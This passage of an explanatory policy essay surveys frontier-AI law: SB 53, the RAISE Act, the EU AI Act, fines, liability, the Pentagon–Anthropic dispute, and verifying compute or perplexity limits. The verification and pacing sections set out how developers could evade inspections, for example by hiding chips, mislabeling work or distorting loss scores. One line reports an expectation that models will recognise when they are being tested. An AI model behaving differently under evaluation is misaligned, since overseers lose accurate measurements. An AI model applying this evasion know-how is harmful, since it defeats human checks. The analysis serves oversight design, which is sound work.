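A law can turn an evaluator's warning into an order to stop. It applies to developers that would never have invited an evaluator in, and it still applies when a company changes leaders or falls behind its competitors. Because rivals must obey it too, a careful company loses fewer customers by taking the precautions the law requires.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." His reason is that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

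But legislators can repeal a law, and a government can enforce it badly. A government can also use its power to make a developer less careful, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic in 2026.

### The laws in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

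These large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the state can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so companies can no longer freely ignore their published promises. But each company still writes its own framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore probably restrains careful companies more than careless ones, because a developer that promised little has few commitments to break.

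New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies when they offer models in Europe.

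| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
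| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, and can fine a developer that refuses. California and New York rely mainly on publicity and fines.

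All three laws are weak on models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The state does not test the models. The EU's Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the market. No regulator in any of the three places can order a company to stop using a model to build its successor.

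The reporting rules may also miss useful warnings. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. In the final text, for example, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured, by which time a report would be too late to warn anyone.

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. New York cannot enforce its law until January, and the Commission gained the power to fine AI developers only four months ago. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. California's annual reports on incidents begin in January 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they will contain only anonymized and aggregated information,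 so the public may not learn which company had which incident.

### Whether the fines are large enough

Suppose that a company cares only about money. Let *G* be what it would gain by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance that the government detects the violation and collects the fine. The company obeys when

qF > G.

Imagine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. The table shows the largest gain that each fine would deter.

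| | Largest fine | If the chance of punishment is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $750 million |

Suppose that skipping a safety test would let this developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $1 billion. The European fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above two-thirds. California's fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain, unless the state could prove more than a thousand separate violations. A $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for this company, and only about 18 hours' revenue even for a developer that makes $500 million a year.

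Both states had considered larger fines. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. The cuts probably made little difference to the largest developers, because $30 million would not outweigh a gain of $1 billion either. Europe's fine is a stronger deterrent because it grows with the company.

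A company may also obey because its executives dislike breaking the law, or because a public case could drive away customers or help people who want to sue it. If *R* is the value of everything else it would lose, the condition becomes *q*(*F* + *R*) > *G*. In the example, *R* would have to be more than $999 million in California, even if punishment were certain. SB 53 therefore depends heavily on publicity and conscience. A fine this small could even lead companies to treat it as a price, as parents did at Haifa's day-care centers.

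Raising the chance of detecting violations also helps. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing employees responsible for assessing safety risks who reasonably believe that the company endangers the public. The law does not require an independent audit, so the state relies mostly on what companies and their employees tell it. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

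A regulator that can block a release takes away the gain as well as imposing a fine. The company then profits only if it escapes detection, so it obeys when

qF > (1 − q)G.

If a regulator can block a dangerous model before release, the chance of detection needed to deter a selfish company falls from 67% to 40%, assuming the European fine and a gain of $1 billion. With a fine of $1 million, the chance would have to be 99.9%, so the company would still try to get the model past the regulator. But the regulator would stop the model whenever it detected the danger, whereas a fine comes after the public has already been exposed to it.

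Deterrence fails completely if a company expects to reach superintelligence first and believes that the gain will exceed any fine, or that it will be too powerful to punish. Someone then has to stop the company physically, for instance by cutting off its computing power, before it gets there.

### Who checks, and for how long

The deterrence condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but people check less when they trust a company. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modeled how this changes developers' behavior. In their model, users repeatedly decide whether to adopt an AI system and whether to spend resources checking that it is safe. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to build, and unsafe ones, which bring a penalty when people use them. Users and developers gradually copy whatever has worked best for their peers.

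In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 units per round when a user adopts its system, and safety costs 0.5. If users never check, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 4 minus the penalty. Safety therefore pays only if the penalty is above 0.5. This is the deterrence condition again, with the penalty standing for the expected fine.

If users always check and leave after one bad experience, an unsafe developer is paid for only one round in ten. It earns an average of at most 0.4 per round, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer, so being safe is more profitable even without a penalty. But checking costs money, and users who have met only safe developers are tempted to stop checking.

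Bashir and colleagues ran the model with a penalty of only 0.1. When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers quickly became safe and stayed that way. When each check reduced it by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles because users checked less, developers exploited them, and users started checking more again. When each check reduced it by 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

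If the penalty for building unsafe AI is larger than the cost of safety, a market in which everyone builds and uses safe AI is stable. But if unsafe AI does users more harm than good, a market in which developers build unsafe AI and nobody buys it is also stable. A penalty large enough to keep a safe market safe may therefore not be enough to make an unsafe market safe.

The users in this model can protect themselves by leaving, as a bank can by switching AI suppliers. People who never used an AI system can't avoid a pandemic it helped to cause, and a system kept inside the company has no outside users to check it. For catastrophic risks, regulators and evaluators have to do the checking, and they may relax for the same reason as users. After several years without a disaster, a legislature might cut the inspectors' budget just when developers have begun to count on not being inspected.

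### Proposals for a federal law

The United States has no comparable federal law, although legislators have introduced many bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with support from Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill's requirements depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and audits by licensed verifiers.

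In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going further by giving the government the power to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

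In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. He explains that Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 because it was unclear what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real danger. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

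By November he was asking for more. His five principles for legislation are:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test frontier models, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
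4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block would extend to training and internal use. That would fill the largest gap in the California, New York and European laws, but it would also give officials much more control over a company's research. An agency can examine a finished model before deciding on its release, but to decide on a training run it has to predict what the model will be able to do.

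The Senate has considered similar powers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. A bill for safety reviews stalled in the Senate on September 29, the day of the White House Accord. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI, but it would also need a law to bind an unwilling developer.

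Unpassed bills expire in January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expects them to regulate AI much more actively and that some Republicans may join them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a strong law before 2029 would probably need the president's agreement or many Republican votes.

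### Whether federal law should replace state law

A federal law could replace the state laws or add to them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. A draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would also have overridden them. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and it wants states to remain free to regulate other matters, such as child safety.

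Supporters of a single national law usually argue that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and might conflict. Federal agencies also have classified information about foreign threats that state attorneys general lack. The argument about expense is fairly weak for frontier safety, because the strictest rules apply only to a few very rich companies, and New York rewrote its law partly to match California's.

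Overriding state law would make safety depend more on one government, because no state could step in if federal officials enforced the law badly. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX illustrate the value of having several regulators. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane within a day, European regulators did so a day later, and the FAA, which had certified the plane, grounded it the day after that.

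A good compromise might be a federal minimum that states could exceed. Developers would then follow the strictest large state, as carmakers have often done with California's pollution rules. Opponents can reasonably object that this would let one state's legislature set policy for the whole country.

### Liability

Courts can also make developers compensate the people they harm. SB 53 lets only California's attorney general sue for its penalties, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says that private citizens cannot sue under New York's law either. A victim can still sue for negligence, but usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Proving the cause may be difficult when the evidence is inside the company.

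Under a negligence rule, a developer might avoid liability by following the industry's usual practice. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to find precautions against accidents that the usual practice doesn't prevent. New European rules that treat software, including AI, as a product impose a form of strict liability for defects from December 9, 2026.

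Liability has an advantage over detailed regulation because nobody has to know the right precaution in advance. The developer, which knows most about its own models, decides what to do and pays for the damage if it is wrong. But, as with an insurer, the threat of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to hold developers liable for risking catastrophes too large for them to pay for. When a small accident shows that a developer was risking a far larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a careless practice has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from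 the catastrophe. To make the company bear all of it, a court would have to order it to pay about $10.1 billion for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind, since it did little damage but suggested that much worse was possible. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that chance. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 100 times the compensation.

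### When regulators serve the industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained why regulatory capture is common. Companies have more at stake in a rule than any single voter does, so they follow it more closely and lobby harder. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of seeking capture when it advocates regulation.

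Some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money and exempt smaller competitors, which a company trying to keep rivals out would not normally choose. A limit on the pace of development is more suspicious, because if every company slows by the same proportion, the leader is likely to stay in front, and Anthropic's public models are now ranked first. The limit could still be good policy, since it may protect the public even if it also helps Anthropic. Legislators can judge the rule by its effects and look for versions that protect the public equally well without preserving anyone's lead.

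Capture can also weaken rules. The reductions in California's and New York's fines are consistent with industry pressure, but they may also have been compromises needed to pass the laws.

A regulator may depend on a company because the company has the experts. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The agency had too few staff to do it all, and it did not fully understand the flight control system that contributed to both crashes. An AI agency would struggle even more, since the technology changes every few months and AI companies pay far more than the government. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, which is one reason he would allow licensed private organizations to do the testing.

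### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also push a developer to act less safely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how this happened to Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited two uses that Anthropic considered unsafe: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

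That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

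Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after he signed the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that they were "very close". By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newest model.

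OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Both said the deal had a safety layer, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Many employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic, though. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in their personal capacities.

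Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the narrower law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but did not accept that it could impose such broad penalties.

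On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

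Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her concern could apply to any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

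The Pentagon had a serious argument that the government, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military uses Anthropic's models. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon could have removed that risk by ending the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. The wider ban punished Anthropic for a restriction that the Pentagon had accepted for months.

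Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, more than a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, California's AI safety law. A selfish company would conclude that refusing the Pentagon is far more dangerous than breaking that law. And since another supplier was ready within hours, Anthropic's refusal may have barely changed what the military can do with AI.

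### Giving the same government the power to block models

Anyone who wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models has to consider how an administration might use that power in a similar dispute. If it had existed in February 2026, officials could have delayed Anthropic's next model until the company accepted the Pentagon's terms, and called the delay a safety decision.

Amodei would limit the power to a few specific risks, require an outside assessment, and have the government follow a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. These limits would help, but a company might not be able to enforce them in time. Almost six months passed between Hegseth's formal designation and Judge Lin's ruling, which is long enough for a developer to lose its place at the frontier, and the appeals could take years.

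A deadline could reduce this danger. The developer could release a model unless the agency gave public reasons for blocking it within, say, 60 days. But an understaffed agency would let some dangerous models through by running out of time, so the deadline should probably not apply to irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

Congress could also separate the officials who buy AI from those who judge its safety. An AI safety agency could be independent of the Pentagon and the White House, much as Madison wanted the branches of government to be independent of each other. Its leaders might serve fixed terms, for example, although courts have recently given presidents more freedom to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

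Favoritism could be harder to correct than punishment. A company that the government treats unfairly can sue, as Anthropic did. If the agency approves a dangerous model because the president likes the company that made it, there may be nobody with both the evidence and the legal standing to challenge the approval. Requiring the agency to publish the outside assessment before it decides would at least give Congress, the states and other governments a chance to notice.

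## Verifying limits across companies and countries

A national law cannot reach a developer that trains its models abroad and uses them there. The European Union and California cannot inspect a data center in China, and China cannot inspect one in Texas. Governments can pressure foreign developers by restricting their access to customers or advanced chips. These restrictions may slow a rival, but they don't reveal what it is doing with the chips it already has.

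Few developers or governments will accept a limit if they suspect that their competitors are ignoring it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, playing safe benefited a player only if the other player did too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem between states. A country that takes precautions alone weakens its own AI industry and may still suffer from an uncontrolled system built elsewhere.

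Limits are easier to verify inside one country, where a law can force every company to admit inspectors. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. He adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Two rival governments share no regulator, so they would have to create an inspection system that both could accept.

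### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, studied how one country could check that another's large-scale AI work follows agreed rules, without learning its secrets. They reviewed research on computer security and arms control and interviewed 18 experts. They define large-scale work as work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

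They concentrate on chips because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has countless other uses, and algorithms take up very little physical space.

Under their plan, companies would confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
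3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large groups of undeclared chips.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. But a violator only has to get past one of the four checks, and will presumably choose the easiest. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centers, a determined violator would build a hidden data center and have an 80% chance of escaping detection. Better checks on declarations wouldn't reduce that chance.

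This is a simplification. A secret data center large enough to matter could cost billions of dollars, so some violators would accept a higher risk of detection to save money. Others might commit several small violations that add up to a large one.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four points, so several layers would back one another up.

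| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their own activity | Basic versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them | Countries may not trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
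| Physical sensors | Instruments measure power use, for example, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Needs development | Measurements have margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can safely report violations | Could start soon | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
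| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

A company would not let foreign inspectors copy its models, so the technical layers have to protect secrets as well as detect violations. One method uses a small group of computers that both sides have physically secured. They can take in a large amount of confidential data but can output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Another method, Confidential Computing, uses chips that release encrypted data only to a program that both sides have examined. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

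Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a particular violation, independently of the others. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 88%. If only three of the layers can detect hidden data centers, the chance of detecting one is about 66%, and that figure matters more if violators choose the easiest way to evade detection.

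The layers probably aren't independent. A government that frightens its citizens into silence weakens both whistleblower programs and interviews. Network taps and sensors may rely on the same secure computers for analysis, so one fault could disable both. If the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and the three that depend on people did too, the system would in effect have two layers and would detect the violation with a probability of only 0.51.

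Adding layers also adds false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly signals a violation in 5% of inspections, about 26% of inspections will produce at least one false alarm. Governments would need a way to investigate an alarm without treating it as a betrayal.

Verification can also cause harm. Inspectors might steal secrets, and a device that can shut down another country's chips would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

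### From declaration to response

Larsen and Dean suggested that a company be allowed to use at most 15% of its computing power for research on making AI more capable. A company with a million chips could then use up to 150,000 of them for this research and would have to use the rest for other work, such as serving customers or studying safety.

The company would first declare its chips and the jobs they had run. Inspectors would choose some of these jobs at random and repeat parts of them on secure computers. If the results didn't match, that would show the declaration was false.

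Next, inspectors would check whether the company had put each job in the right category. This is probably the hardest step for this rule. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company can use its models' answers to train better models. The agreement would have to specify how to count such cases, and inspectors would need enough expertise to notice dishonest labels.

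Inspectors would then add up the declared work and compare it with what the company's chips could have done, estimated partly from their power use. If this estimate could be wrong by 2%, as many as 20,000 of the million chips might be doing secret research. That would give the company about 13% more research computing power than the cap allowed. An agreement could tolerate an error of that size, but inspectors would have to work hard to keep it from growing.

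Finally, inspectors would look for chips that the company or its government had hidden. They could check that chips were still in their declared data centers, and satellite images might reveal suspicious buildings. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could also help.

If inspectors found a discrepancy, they would first ask for an explanation, since a faulty meter can look like a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could then open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, or ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips involved. An agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. It could also require governments to report violations by their own companies, so that a government that stayed silent would itself come under suspicion.

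Inspectors can't punish a great power for breaking an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, responds to serious cases mainly by referring them to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. If those two countries agreed to limit AI, each would have to respond to the other's violations itself. It could stop observing the limit, impose sanctions or cut off supplies of chips. As a last resort, it could launch cyberattacks or military strikes.

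The response to a violation has to come quickly. A company that broke the research cap could move hundreds of thousands of chips back to research, and leads between developers last only months. If inspectors needed a year to confirm the violation, the company might already have pulled ahead.

### Whether the tools will be ready in time

Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of them. Until there is substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the three technical layers. Researchers still need better ways to detect falsified records and to predict how much power a given job should use. Engineers need to build tamper-proof enclosures and trustworthy sensors. Companies could volunteer for trials, and governments could pay experts to try to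 defeat the equipment.

It is uncertain how long it will take to put verification hardware in place. A new chip usually takes years to get from design to data center, and countries might then have to replace the insecure chips they already own. Devices that attach to existing chips could probably be ready sooner. Nuclear inspectors had decades to refine their methods, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers slow down a lot.

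An agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. These methods work best for detecting violations that many people have to know about, which is a good reason to choose a rule that a company can't break without telling much of its staff.

Verification also becomes harder over time, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let a small group do what takes an enormous data center today. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back any given capability forever. It could still give governments time to understand a new capability and prepare defenses before it spreads.

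### What to limit

Even perfect inspectors can only enforce the rule that governments set. Proposed limits cover the computing power used for research, how soon companies may use new models for research, what models can do, and how well they predict text.

The last of these comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed it in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. If the model gave the correct tokens in a test passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N, its loss is

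loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its *perplexity* is e^loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress in this kind of prediction. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

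*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on chips alone would miss those gains, but perplexity would reflect at least some of them.

Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

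Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the details.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable.

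He also thinks that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

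Kaplan works for a rival of OpenAI, but others have raised similar concerns. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models that reason before they answer. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially because companies would put more effort into other kinds of training under a limit.

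Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because even a flawed limit would slow AI development and could improve over time. They would want a third party to judge compliance, with auditors who could read the training code and data and try to bring out any abilities a company had disguised.

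The table compares the four limits, assuming a developer that wants to evade them.

| What the rule limits | What inspectors must find out | How it could fail | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI research | What every large group of chips is doing | Mislabeled work, hidden chips | Highest, if inspectors have good access |
| Use of new models during a waiting period | Which models do research, and since when | Disputes over what counts as a new model, secret use by a small team | Fairly high at a large company |
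| Perplexity | How well a model predicts agreed texts | Distorted scores, progress in later training | Low without expert auditors |
| Capability | What a finished model can do | Tests that miss or understate abilities | Lowest |

A cap on research computing power is the hardest limit to game because chips are physical objects and a company needs many of them. Its main weakness is the boundary between permitted and restricted work. More efficient methods would also let a company achieve more within the cap, although less computing power for experiments should slow the discovery of those methods.

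Waiting periods suit existing inspection methods. Hundreds of employees would notice if their company told them to start using a new model before the wait was over, and any of them could report it. A small team could break the rule more quietly, using too little computing power for sensors to detect, but it would gain less than a whole company would.

A capability threshold targets the danger most directly because it restricts a model based on what it can do. But a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to look hard for its model's abilities, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested. If the rule also lets a company continue once it shows its safeguards are adequate, somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Lifland thinks such disputed judgments are unavoidable at present. He still wants the government to be able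 to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

All four limits can leave a company with unused progress, which researchers call an *overhang*. Under a perplexity limit, for example, a company could keep inventing better training methods and save them. If the limit ended or the company broke it, the company could use those methods to catch up very quickly. Somebody might also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict both the largest training runs and research on pretraining methods.

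Combining several limits would make evasion harder. Kaplan suggests tracking loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also see perplexity as one part of a larger system. A cap on research computing power and a waiting period seem the best foundation for that system, because inspectors could check them without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

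### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but they are not discussing a limit on AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks partly because the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

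In September the US and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, noted that mistrust and American accusations of AI theft stood in the way. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the system, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

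The next round of talks was due alongside a summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government had publicly said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

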